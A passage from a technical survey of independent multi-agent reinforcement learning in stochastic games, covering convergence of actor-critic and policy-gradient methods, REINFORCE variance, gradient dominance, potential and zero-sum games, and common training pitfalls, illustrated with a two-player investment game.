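$$V_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)V_i(s) + \eta \sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q_i(s,(b,a_{-i})).$$

The player also passes the scores $Q_i(s,(b,a_{-i}))$, one for each action $b$, to a no-regret rule for state $s$. This rule can be Hedge, which gives exponentially more weight to actions with higher past scores, or projected gradient ascent. Each player may use a different rule in each state. As the number of visits $n$ grows, the step sizes shrink like $n^{-b}$ for the tables and $n^{-c}$ for the policies, with $1/2 < b < c < 1$, so the policies slow down more than the tables do.

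With probability $\varepsilon_t$, each player ignores the policy and takes a uniformly random action. If $\varepsilon_t = 1/\log(e+t)$, where $e$ is Euler's number, then AMCR and the errors in the tables go to zero almost surely. The regret per visit also vanishes in each state, even in states whose share of the steps goes to zero.

The proof divides the run into blocks that are long enough for every table entry to move substantially towards the values of the current policies, but short enough that the policies change very little. The error at the end of a block is therefore a fixed fraction of the error at its start, plus terms that vanish.

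D'Andrea and Light's condition on the game is weaker than Zhang's bound on travel times between states. The investment game violates Zhang's bound but meets the weaker condition, because random investment eventually leads to state 1.

This generality leads to slow rates. With $\varepsilon_t = (t+1)^{-r}$, expected AMCR is at most of order $T^{-r}$ for any $r$ below $1/(2N(d+1)+4)$, where $d$ is the largest number of transitions needed to get from one state to another under random play. The rate depends on the number of players because, in the worst case, all $N$ of them have to explore at the same time at each transition and once more to try a particular joint action. For the investment game this gives $r < 1/12$, and a closer analysis of the game's transitions improves the limit to $r < 1/10$. Even at $r = 1/10$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. With ten players and $d=1$,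 the exponent is below $1/44$. It remains open whether a sharper analysis of the same algorithm is possible.

The policy gradient algorithm needs neither tables nor the other players' actions. At the end of an episode, each player adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions they took and multiplies the sum by their total payoff. The player then moves their policy slightly in the resulting direction and projects it back onto valid probabilities. Actions that occurred in episodes with high total payoffs become more likely.

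Payoffs received before an action add noise to this estimate but no bias, because the gradient term has mean zero given the past. Payoffs from the action onwards have the right mean because, with a constant stopping probability, the expected remaining total equals the discounted value.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, exploration $\varepsilon_e = (e+1)^{-1/3}$ in episode $e$, and step sizes of order $e^{-2/3}$, expected AMCR after $E$ episodes is at most

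$$C\,\frac{N}{1-\gamma}\,A_{\max}^{3/2}\sqrt{S}\;E^{-1/3},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions of any player, $S$ the number of states and $C$ a universal constant. For two players, two actions, two states and $\gamma = 0.8$, this is $40\,C E^{-1/3}$. If $C$ were 1, the bound would fall to 0.1 after 64 million episodes. AMCR also vanishes almost surely.

Giannou and colleagues use nearly the same update for their local convergence result. D'Andrea and Light's result holds in every finite discounted game from any initial policies, but its conclusion is weaker and concerns the distribution of play.

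### How much an MBCCE allows

That conclusion can be weak, because learners can have no regret and still do worse as a group than in any stationary equilibrium. In the alternating episodes of the investment game, each player expects $25/26 \approx 0.96$ per episode, or 1.92 for the two together. Together they expect 2.5 in all three stationary equilibria at $\gamma=0.8$.

A player can also gain by changing policy permanently. Suppose player 1 always invests in state 0 while player 2 keeps alternating. Player 1 then expects 0.5 in odd episodes and 1.447 in even ones. The average is 0.974, which is more than 0.962, even though investing at any one visit and then returning to the old policy gains nothing on average. Checking one-step deviations is enough to rule out all other profitable deviations from a single fixed profile, but not from a lottery over profiles. This is because a lasting deviation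 changes both how often play visits each state and how much each visit is worth, so the gains and losses no longer cancel.

The set of MBCCEs can be large. In the investment game at $\gamma=0.8$, when episodes can start in either state, both players can have the same average probability of investing at visits to state 0, with any value from $1/3$ to $12/17 \approx 0.71$. In the only stationary equilibrium where they invest equally often, this probability is $1/2$.

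No proof that uses only the two learning tasks could narrow this set. For every MBCCE, D'Andrea and Light construct algorithms with vanishing statewise regret and vanishing estimation error whose record of play converges to that equilibrium. This holds for episodes and, under the earlier condition on random play, for continuing play.

In the construction for a continuing run, the players agree in advance on a sequence of profiles and target states that represents the equilibrium, and then play in cycles. In cycle $m$, they act at random until they reach the target state, then follow the chosen profile for $m$ steps. The cycles get longer while the expected time to reach each target stays bounded, so the share of steps played at random goes to zero. No one would train agents this way, and ordinary algorithms may well approach a smaller set. Proving that they do would require using more properties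 of these algorithms than their regret and estimation error.

If no single player has much influence on the next state, play approximately yields a more familiar equilibrium, the stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. The observed frequencies of joint actions in each state define a stationary joint policy, which in the long run is the visit-weighted average described earlier. This policy can fail to be a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium only because averaging changes the continuation values, and in these games that change matters little.

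D'Andrea and Light make this precise for games in which the next state depends on a weighted average of the players' actions. In one example, $N$ players use a common resource that is either good or degraded, and the transition probabilities depend linearly on average use. Suppose payoffs and average use are such that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every transition probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the largest effect of average use on a transition probability is 0.5, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the actor–critic's estimates converge, or if policy-gradient episodes can start in either state, the gain from any policy change is eventually at most 0.048 per step for 100 players and 0.0048 for 1,000. For the two-player investment game at $\gamma=0.8$, the same theorem gives a bound of 1.33, which is larger than the range of payoffs.

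## Learning from separate episodes

If the players keep their policies fixed for a whole episode, each player's total payoff is an unbiased sample of the value of those policies. Learners can therefore use the record of each episode to estimate how to improve their policies.

### One episode, one update

Giannou and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. In episode $n$:

1. Each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_{i,n}$.
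2. The players follow these policies until play stops.
3. Each player uses the record of the episode to compute an estimate $\hat v_{i,n}$ of the gradient of their own value with respect to their own policy.
4. Each player updates their policy to $\pi_{i,n+1} = \mathrm{proj}(\pi_{i,n} + \alpha_n \hat v_{i,n})$, and the next episode begins.

Here $\alpha_n$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{proj}$ returns the nearest list of valid probabilities. D'Andrea and Light's episodic algorithm uses the same loop. The theory covers players who know their exact gradients, players who receive noisy but unbiased ones, and players who see only states, their own actions and their own payoffs. The last group can estimate their gradients with REINFORCE.

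### Why REINFORCE is unbiased

Let $\tau$ be the record of an episode, $R_i(\tau)$ player $i$'s total payoff in it, and $T$ its last step. The estimator is

$$\hat v_i = R_i(\tau)\,\Lambda_i(\tau), \qquad \Lambda_i(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_i \log \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_t).$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_i(a\mid s)$ has a single nonzero entry, $1/\pi_i(a\mid s)$. So each time the player takes action $a$ in state $s$, the entry for that pair grows by $R_i(\tau)/\pi_i(a\mid s)$. Dividing by the probability compensates for rare actions appearing in few episodes.

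To see that the estimator is unbiased, write out the probability of an episode:

$$\Pr_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\prod_j \pi_j(a_{j,t}\mid s_t)\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(1-\zeta(s_t,a_t)\big)P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\cdot\;\zeta(s_T,a_T).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the terms $\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_t)$ depend on player $i$'s policy. Hence $\nabla_i \Pr_\pi(\tau) = \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,\Lambda_i(\tau)$, and

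$$\nabla_i V_i(\pi;\rho) = \sum_\tau R_i(\tau)\,\nabla_i \Pr_\pi(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,R_i(\tau)\,\Lambda_i(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\hat v_i].$$

The transition probabilities, the stopping probabilities and the other players' policies drop out, so player $i$ does not need to know them. The stopping probability may even depend on play. But every player's policy must stay fixed for the whole episode, because otherwise no single profile $\pi$ gives the probability of $\tau$.

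The mean of the entry for $(s,a)$ is $\tilde d_\pi(s)\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ plus a term that is the same for every action in $s$, where $\tilde d_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ per episode. This term comes from payoffs received before the visits. It has no effect on learning because adding the same number to every action's entry in a state doesn't change the projection.

### How noisy it is

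If payoffs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and player $i$ has $A_i$ actions, Giannou and colleagues bound the variance of the estimator by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat v_i - \nabla_i V_i\|^2 \le \frac{24 A_i}{\kappa_i\,\zeta^4},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the smallest probability that the player gives to any action. The total payoff is at most the episode length $L$, and $\|\Lambda_i\|^2$ is at most $L$ times a sum of terms $1/\pi_i^2$. An action with probability $\pi_i$ contributes such a term only when the player takes it, which cancels one factor of $1/\pi_i$. What remains is of order $\mathbb{E}[L^4]/\kappa_i$, and the fourth moment of a geometric length is at most $24/\zeta^4$.

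An example with no signal at all shows how large the noise can be. Suppose there is one state, every step pays 1 whatever the player does, and the player takes one of two actions with probability $p$. The true gradient favours neither action. The estimated difference between their two entries has mean zero and variance

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^3]}{p(1-p)} = \frac{6-6\zeta+\zeta^2}{\zeta^3\,p(1-p)}.$$

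| $\zeta$ | $p$ | Standard deviation of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 739 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4,874 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 24,495 |

Here the variance grows as $1/\zeta^3$, not $1/\zeta^4$, because part of the noise in the general bound shifts both entries equally. Even so, making episodes ten times longer multiplies the standard deviation by about 33. Players can reduce the noise by leaving out payoffs received before an action and subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action.

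### What exploration costs

As a policy approaches a deterministic one, $\kappa_i$ goes to 0 and the variance bound becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to play a slightly randomised version of the policy,

$$\hat\pi_{i,n} = (1-\varepsilon_n)\,\pi_{i,n} + \varepsilon_n\,\mathrm{Unif},$$

so that no action has a probability below $\varepsilon_n/A_i$. The variance is then at most $24A_i^2/(\varepsilon_n\zeta^4)$. The price is bias, because the players now estimate the gradient at $\hat\pi_n$ instead of $\pi_n$. The error is at most $G\varepsilon_n$, where $G$ grows as $1/\zeta^3$.

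The learners settle only if the total bias $\sum\alpha_n\varepsilon_n$ and the total noise $\sum\alpha_n^2/\varepsilon_n$ are both finite, while $\sum\alpha_n$ is infinite so that the learners can still move. If $\alpha_n$ shrinks like $n^{-b}$ and $\varepsilon_n$ like $n^{-r}$, this requires $1-b < r < 2b-1$. Such an $r$ exists only if $b > 2/3$, so learners who see only payoffs must shrink their steps faster than learners with better gradients, who need only $b > 1/2$.

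Keeping $\varepsilon$ constant can change the equilibrium. In the investment game with $\gamma = 0.71$, investing is worthwhile if the other player invests in state 0 with probability below 0.025. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a player who intends never to invest still invests 5% of the time, which exceeds this threshold. Accidental investment in state 1 also makes reaching that state less attractive. As a result, neither player wants to invest, whereas one of them would without exploration. The loss is small here because $\gamma$ is so close to its threshold of 0.706.

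### Gradient dominance

A player's value is not a concave function of their policy, so following its gradient might be expected to lead to poor local optima. Stochastic games avoid this through a property called gradient dominance. For any profile $\pi$ and any alternative policy $\pi_i'$ of player $i$,

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};\rho) - V_i(\pi;\rho) \;\le\; C \max_{\bar\pi_i}\,\big\langle \nabla_i V_i(\pi;\rho),\, \bar\pi_i-\pi_i\big\rangle.$$

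The left-hand side is the gain from a deviation of any size. The maximum on the right is the steepest first-order improvement available. $C$ is the mismatch coefficient, here the largest ratio of expected visits to a state under two profiles.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the gain. Let $\pi'$ be the profile after the deviation and $A_i(\pi;s,a)$ the gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to $\pi$. Adding up these one-step gains along an episode played with $\pi'$ makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

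$$V_i(\pi';\rho) - V_i(\pi;\rho) = \sum_s \tilde d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi_i'(a\mid s)\,A_i(\pi;s,a) \le \sum_s \tilde d_{\pi'}(s)\,\max_a A_i(\pi;s,a).$$

The maximum is never negative, because the one-step gain averages zero under the player's current policy. Replacing $\tilde d_{\pi'}(s)$ by $C\,\tilde d_\pi(s)$ therefore cannot decrease the sum. The gradient has entries $\tilde d_\pi(s)\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$, so $\sum_s \tilde d_\pi(s)\max_a A_i(\pi;s,a)$ is the largest first-order improvement.

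A profile is first-order stationary if no player can improve to first order. The right-hand side is then zero for every player, so no player gains from a deviation of any size and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is first-order stationary, because no player has a direction of improvement there. If the steepest improvement is at most $\eta$ for every player, the profile is a $C\eta$-Nash equilibrium.

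The size of $C$ determines how much a small gradient guarantees. An episode visits $s$ at least $\rho(s)$ times on average, because it may start there, and at most $1/\zeta$ times in total. So

$$C \le \frac{1}{\zeta\,\min_s\rho(s)}.$$

In the investment game with $\gamma=0.8$, this bound is 50 and the actual coefficient is about 12 if one episode in ten starts in state 1. If one in a hundred does, the actual coefficient is about 115.

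### Which equilibria attract the learners

Gradient dominance identifies the possible resting points but does not show that the learners reach one. Giannou and colleagues study this question for individual equilibria rather than for classes of games. Let $v(\pi)$ collect all the players' gradients. They consider three increasingly strong conditions on a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$:

- It is stable if $\langle v(\pi), \pi-\pi^*\rangle < 0$ for every other profile $\pi$ close to it, so that the gradients point back towards $\pi^*$.
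- It is second-order stationary if $(\pi-\pi^*)^\top J(\pi-\pi^*) < 0$ for every other profile $\pi$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $v$ at $\pi^*$. Near $\pi^*$, the inner product is then at most $-\mu\|\pi-\pi^*\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$.
- It is strict if it is deterministic and every move away from it causes a first-order loss. The inner product is then at most $-\mu\|\pi-\pi^*\|$.

In almost all games, every deterministic equilibrium is strict. Giannou and colleagues point out that it is hard to construct a second-order stationary equilibrium that is not strict.

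The investment game at $\gamma=0.8$ has equilibria that attract learners and one that repels them. Suppose episodes can start in either state and nobody invests in state 1. If the players invest in state 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the slopes of their values are

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = K\left(\tfrac12-q\right), \qquad \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial q} = K\left(\tfrac12-p\right),$$

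with the same positive factor $K$, which depends on $p+q$. At the equilibrium where both invest half the time, the inner product in the stability condition is $-2K(p-\frac12)(q-\frac12)$. This is positive whenever one player is above $1/2$ and the other below, so the equilibrium is unstable. Under small gradient steps the difference $p-q$ grows until one player always invests and the other never does. Both of these equilibria are strict, and whoever starts out investing more becomes the investor.

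### Local convergence and its rate

Giannou and colleagues study learners who use step sizes $\alpha_n = \alpha/(n+m)^b$ and start close enough to a stable equilibrium. They prove that, for any $\delta>0$, the learners' policies converge to that equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is small enough or $m$ is large enough. Learners who use REINFORCE must also let exploration shrink at one of the rates given above.

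Second-order stationarity adds a rate. For REINFORCE with $b=1$ and $\varepsilon_n$ of order $n^{-1/2}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_n-\pi^*\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

given that the policies stay near $\pi^*$. The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Exploration bias adds about $\varepsilon_n$ to the squared distance and noise adds about $\alpha_n/\varepsilon_n$, and with $\alpha_n$ of order $1/n$ they are equal when $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The distance itself shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. Unbiased gradients with bounded noise give $O(1/n)$ for the squared distance, and exact gradients with a suitable constant step size give geometric convergence.

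The rate also requires $2\mu\alpha > 1/2$. Otherwise it drops to $n^{-2\mu\alpha}$, which can be very slow. The players do not know $\mu$. A large $m$ helps because it keeps the early steps small without reducing $\alpha$.

For deterministic equilibria a small change to the update makes convergence exact. Instead of projecting after every step and discarding the remainder, each player keeps a running sum and projects only to obtain a policy:

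$$y_{n+1} = y_n + \alpha_n\hat v_n, \qquad \pi_{n+1} = \mathrm{proj}(y_{n+1}).$$

Suppose a player has two actions in some state and the equilibrium uses only the first. The projected policy plays the second with probability 0 once its sum is at least 1 below the first action's sum. Near the equilibrium, this gap grows by at least $c\,\alpha_n$ on average in each episode, for some $c>0$. The step sizes add up to infinity, while the accumulated noise and bias stay bounded with high probability, so the gap eventually exceeds 1 and stays above it. With the ordinary projection, a single misleading estimate can move the policy away from the equilibrium again, because the player has kept no record of the earlier evidence.

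Giannou and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting values, the learned policies reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of episodes scales as $(MSA/(c\alpha))^{1/(1-b)}$, where $M$ is the initial distance and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. At $b = 3/4$ the exponent is 4. At $b = 1$ the formula no longer applies, and the number of episodes can be exponential in $M/(c\alpha)$ because the sum of the step sizes grows only logarithmically. Players who still need to explore keep deviating from the learned policy with a small, shrinking probability, so their actual play only approaches the equilibrium.

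All of these guarantees are local. They apply to learners who start near a particular equilibrium, and they provide no method for finding such a starting point. Games can have several equilibria, as the investment game does, and gradient learners can also be drawn into cycles that contain no equilibrium. Even after a good start, an unlucky run of noisy estimates can carry the policies out of the region of attraction. Giannou and colleagues note that these obstacles already exist in games with one state, so a global theorem needs assumptions about the whole game.

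### Zero-sum games and two speeds of learning

Two-player zero-sum games have enough structure for a global result, but not if both players follow plain gradients at the same speed. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed $1/2$. Player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$, so with a common step size $\alpha$ the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + 4\alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\alpha x.$$

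Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+16\alpha^2$. The players spiral outwards around the equilibrium until they reach the limits of the valid probabilities. Averaging their policies would solve this in a one-shot game, but not always in a game with several states.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) solves this by giving the players very different step sizes. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves their own worst-case value. In matching pennies with small step sizes $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$, the quantity $x^2/\alpha_x + y^2/\alpha_y$ stays nearly constant away from the limits. Since $|y|$ cannot exceed $1/2$, $|x|$ is at most about $\frac12\sqrt{\alpha_x/\alpha_y}$ in the cycle that remains. If player 1 is 10,000 times slower, $|x|$ stays within 0.005 and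 an opponent can gain at most 0.01 from it. Player 2 may keep swinging between playing heads nearly always and playing tails nearly always.

Their theorem covers every finite zero-sum random-stopping game with a finite mismatch coefficient. Each player sees only the states, their own actions and the payoffs, and both use REINFORCE with exploration. For a target accuracy $\eta$, the slow player's step size is of order $\eta^{10.5}$ and the fast player's of order $\eta^6$. Written for a slow player 1, the guarantee is

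$$V^*(\rho) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1E\sum_{k=1}^E \min_{y}V(x_k,y;\rho)\right] \le \eta$$

after a number of episodes $E$ that is polynomial in $1/\eta$, $1/\zeta$, the mismatch coefficient and the numbers of states and actions. At $\eta=0.1$ the step sizes are about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$, up to constants, though Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich did not try to optimise them.

The theorem bounds an average over episodes, so a policy drawn at random from the slow player's past policies is nearly optimal in expectation. The slow player's last policy may not be, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the fast player. To obtain good policies for both, the players can repeat the procedure with their roles exchanged. They must also agree beforehand who will be slow, which is a small departure from independent learning.

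The proof applies gradient dominance to both players, with an extra term, $2\varepsilon/\zeta^3$ times the mismatch coefficient, for the error that exploration causes. Its mismatch condition is weaker than the one Giannou and colleagues use, because the coefficient compares $\rho$ only with the visits that arise when one player best-responds. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich give a five-state game where this coefficient is finite but the ratio over all pairs of policies is not.

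They left open whether a method with equal, constant step sizes could make the last policies converge, even in a game with one state. If $R$ contains the payoffs and $S$ the stopping probabilities, the value of such a game is

$$V(x,y) = \frac{x^\top R y}{x^\top S y}.$$

Random stopping puts the policies in the denominator, which removes linearity. The candidate was the extragradient method, in which players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and then use it to step from their original position. It converged in experiments, including in games that violate the condition that the standard convergence proofs require.

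### Markov potential games

Cycling is also impossible if one function tracks every player's incentives. In a Markov potential game there is a function $\Phi$ such that

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};s) - V_i(\pi;s) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};s) - \Phi(\pi;s)$$

for every player, every change of policy and every starting state. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) takes $\Phi$ to be the discounted total of a common payoff $\phi(s,a)$. Games in which all players receive the same payoff are the simplest case, as Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, note.

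The players' separate gradients then form the gradient of $\Phi$, so their simultaneous updates perform gradient ascent on a single bounded function. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the gradient of $\Phi$ approaches zero, and gradient dominance implies that any point with a small gradient is an approximate equilibrium.

The condition is demanding, and the investment game fails it at $\gamma=0.8$ even if nobody ever invests in state 1. Suppose play starts in state 0 with nobody investing, and the players take turns changing their policies there. Player 1 switches to always investing and gains 0.5. Player 2 switches to investing half the time and loses 0.125. Player 1 then goes back to never investing, with no gain or loss, and player 2 also goes back to never investing and loses 0.3125. The policies are back where they began, so the changes in $\Phi$ should add up to zero, but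 they add up to 0.0625. Gradient learners still do well in this game, because following the slopes given earlier always increases $-(p-\frac12)(q-\frac12)$. A potential is therefore sufficient for this kind of convergence but not necessary.

In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov potential games always have deterministic Nash equilibria. They also proved that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time from any starting policies, even when players estimate their gradients from samples. A deterministic equilibrium exists because a single controller maximising $\Phi$ has a deterministic optimal policy, and no player can gain by deviating from it alone. The convergence guarantee applies to the best policy profile found during learning. Giannou and colleagues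 put its rate at $n^{-1/6}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for their own local result, which applies to the policies in use. They suggest combining the two by training with a constant step size for most of the episodes and then shrinking it as $1/n$.

Other methods give stronger guarantees under different assumptions. Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that its last iterates converge to equilibrium for a small enough fixed step size, but gives no rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves a rate of $O(1/K)$ after $K$ updates with exact gradients, and notes that the method fails in a zero-sum game as simple as tic-tac-toe. When noisy payoffs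 are the only feedback, *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) uses a variant of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method to keep both the players' cumulative distance from equilibrium and each player's own regret small.

### Gradients from rollouts of random length

A discounted game that never stops can also supply unbiased gradients if the learners choose when to cut it off at random. Aydın and Eksin (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Networked Policy Gradient over Time-Varying Networks*, do this for Markov potential games. Each gradient estimate uses two consecutive rollouts:

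1. The players start from the initial state and play for $T_1$ transitions, where $\Pr(T_1=t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The state and actions at that moment are a draw from the discounted visit frequencies.
2. They continue for a further $T_2$ transitions, where $\Pr(T_2\ge t) = \gamma^{t/2}$, and add up their payoffs with weights $\gamma^{t/2}$. Step $t$ counts $\gamma^{t/2}\cdot\gamma^{t/2} = \gamma^t$ on average, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the discounted total from the sampled state and actions.

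Splitting the discount between the stopping probability and the weights keeps the estimate bounded. With payoffs of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the weighted sum cannot exceed 200, whereas an unweighted sum up to a random stop has no upper limit. Estimating one gradient takes about 300 transitions on average.

All players must stop at the same moments, which they can arrange by sharing the seed of their random number generators. In this method each player's policy may also depend on the others' parameters, so the players exchange estimates of these parameters over a changing communication network and need to observe the joint action at time $T_1$. Aydın and Eksin prove that the parameters converge almost surely to a stationary point of $\Phi$. They also show that within order $1/\eta^2$ updates, some iterate has an expected squared gradient of at most $\eta$. This rate requires step sizes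 of order $t^{-1/2}$, which the conditions for almost sure convergence exclude. When there are infinitely many states or actions, a stationary point of $\Phi$ need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### Recent results for fixed-length episodes

Work on episodes of exactly $H$ steps has made faster progress, often with weaker equilibria or more information for the players. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduced the error after $T$ iterations from order $(\log T)^5/T$ to order $\log T/T$, for any number of players. At $T=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, this is a drop from 6.6 to 0.0009. Each player lowers its learning rate when its recent regret is very negative. However, the players receive exact expected payoffs and transition probabilities given the others' current policies, so an iteration is not an episode of play.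 To play the equilibrium, the players use shared randomness to draw a past iteration at every step instead of using their last policies, and what they do depends on the step number.

Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, do learn from sampled play. At the start of each episode, a player draws one possible game from their current beliefs, computes an equilibrium of it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. With $S$ states, $A$ and $B$ actions and $K$ episodes, the player's expected regret against the equilibrium total is at most

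$$37HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)},$$

whatever learning algorithm the opponent uses. For two states, two actions each and $H=5$, this bound only becomes informative after about 460,000 episodes. Before that, it exceeds the largest regret possible with payoffs between $-1$ and $1$. Yueh and colleagues' experiments in a predator–prey grid show regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

Policies can have low regret of this kind without being close to equilibrium. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies described earlier, both players earn exactly the equilibrium total but are never in equilibrium.

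### When a time limit is not an ending

Simulators often reset after a fixed number of steps to keep episodes short. If the game itself would have continued, the learners need to distinguish the reset from a true end of play, where the future is worth 0. At a time-limit reset, the future is worth whatever the players would have earned by continuing.

Suppose the investment game never stops, the players discount with $\gamma=0.95$, and the software returns them to state 0 after every 20 steps. The players estimate values one step at a time, without a clock in the state, and set the future value to 0 at each reset. Since one step in 20 is a last step, the effective discount factor is about $0.95\times0.95 = 0.9025$, below the threshold of 0.923 above which both players invest. In an exact calculation, using each state's own share of last steps when both invest, the players value the improved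 chance of reaching state 1 at 0.474, less than the cost of 0.5. The correct value is 0.516, so a software setting causes one of them to stop investing.

Learners can correct this by keeping the term $\gamma V_i(s')$ at a time limit and dropping it only when the game itself has ended. REINFORCE cannot do this because it has no value estimate, and with $\gamma=0.95$ the steps after the twentieth have 36% of the total weight. It needs a much longer limit, a separate estimate of the remaining value, or a random cut-off with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With a random cut-off, the players should not also discount the payoffs, because that would apply the discount twice and again give 0.9025.

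The symptom is that behaviour changes when only the time limit changes. A simple test is to double the limit and train again. If the limit is a real rule of the task, the players should know how many steps remain.

### Updating before the episode ends

Updating in the middle of an episode breaks the proof that REINFORCE is unbiased, and the resulting error can reinforce itself. Suppose every step gives a payoff of 1 whatever the action, and a player raises one action's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 partway through the episode. If they keep dividing by the old probabilities, a later step adds on average $0.05/0.01 = 5$ to that action's entry in the estimate and $0.95/0.99 = 0.96$ to the other action's entry. The estimate then favours the action only because the player has already moved towards it. Recording and dividing by the probabilities actually used removes this error, but the total payoff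 still comes from a mixture of policies, including any changes the other players made.

Early updates also miss delayed benefits. In the investment game, a player who updates after every step and counts only the payoff just received will learn not to invest, whatever the discount factor.

A less obvious version of this error occurs when learners run many episodes in parallel and update as soon as a few have finished. Out of 100 episodes with stopping probability $\zeta=0.01$, the first ten to finish typically last about ten steps or fewer, although the mean length is 100. Waiting for every episode in the batch to finish avoids favoring short episodes. When the stopping probability is constant and known, the error is easy to detect, because the average length of the episodes used for learning should be close to $1/\zeta$.

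### Starting states that hide a mistake

If the starting distribution misses a state and play may never reach it, the mismatch coefficient can be infinite and a zero gradient no longer implies equilibrium. Let every episode of the investment game start in state 0, with $\gamma = 0.8$, and suppose both players never invest there but would always invest in state 1. Investing in state 1 is a mistake, but they never reach that state and so never learn this. The mistake lowers the value of state 1 from 2.5 to 1.25, which makes investing once in state 0 appear to lose 0.17. Following the gradient therefore leaves both players' strategies unchanged, even though a player who changed both choices together, investing in state 0 but not in state 1, would earn 0.5 per episode instead of 0.

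Exploration may not be enough to correct the mistake. Accidental investments take the players to state 1, but the expected number of visits per episode is proportional to $\varepsilon_n$. The total correction is therefore proportional to $\sum\alpha_n\varepsilon_n$, which the convergence theorem requires to be finite. With small step sizes, the learners can remain stuck forever.

Counting visits to each state exposes the problem. So does searching over whole policies for a best response, which finds the gain of 0.5 that the gradient misses. Starting one episode in ten in state 1 fixes the problem. The players then visit state 1 at least 0.25 times per episode on average and learn not to invest there. After they learn this, investing in state 0 is worth 0.67 and costs 0.5, so the gradient points toward investing in that state.

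## Learning a discounted game along one unbroken run

Without resets, players learn about a state only when play reaches it, and how often that happens depends on their own policies. Suppose each player in the investment game invests in state 0 with probability 0.01. The game then takes about 150 steps to move to state 1 and stays there for four steps on average. In a million steps, the players spend about 26,000 in state 1, spread over about 6,500 stays. They therefore learn much less about state 1 than about state 0, although the decision to invest depends on both.

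Each update also changes the data the players collect afterward. Between two stays in state 1, these players can update their policies in state 0 about 150 times, so their last estimate for state 1 is based on policies they no longer use.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose a player must choose once between two doors that look the same. One leads permanently to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a room that gives 0. If play is split into separate episodes, the player can find the better door by trying each one once. On a single run, every learning rule picks the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two arrangements. Theorems about a single run therefore have to assume that such traps don't exist or use a criterion, such as path convergence, that evaluates play only at the states the players visit.

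### What different papers assume

Papers on continuing play use several conditions to rule out traps:

- Under uniform play, where everyone picks actions uniformly at random, play can get from any state to any other. D'Andrea and Light assume this.
- Under every pair of stationary policies, play from any state reaches any other within $L$ steps on average. Zhang and Cai and colleagues assume this bound on hitting times, as do Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*.
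- Under every pair of deterministic stationary policies, play can get from any state to any other and is aperiodic, meaning that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor above 1. This is the condition of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.
- Under every stationary profile, one step shrinks the difference between any two distributions of states by at least a fixed factor below 1. Zhang and Mu assume this uniform mixing.
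- The mismatch coefficient, computed from the long-run visit frequencies of the never-ending game, is finite. Zhang and Mu assume this too.

These conditions are less alike than they sound. The investment game satisfies some and fails others. A game that switches between two states at every step, whatever the players do, satisfies a different set.

| Condition | Investment game | Swapping game |
|---|---|---|
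| One long-run distribution for each profile | Holds | Holds |
| Irreducible under uniform play | Holds | Holds |
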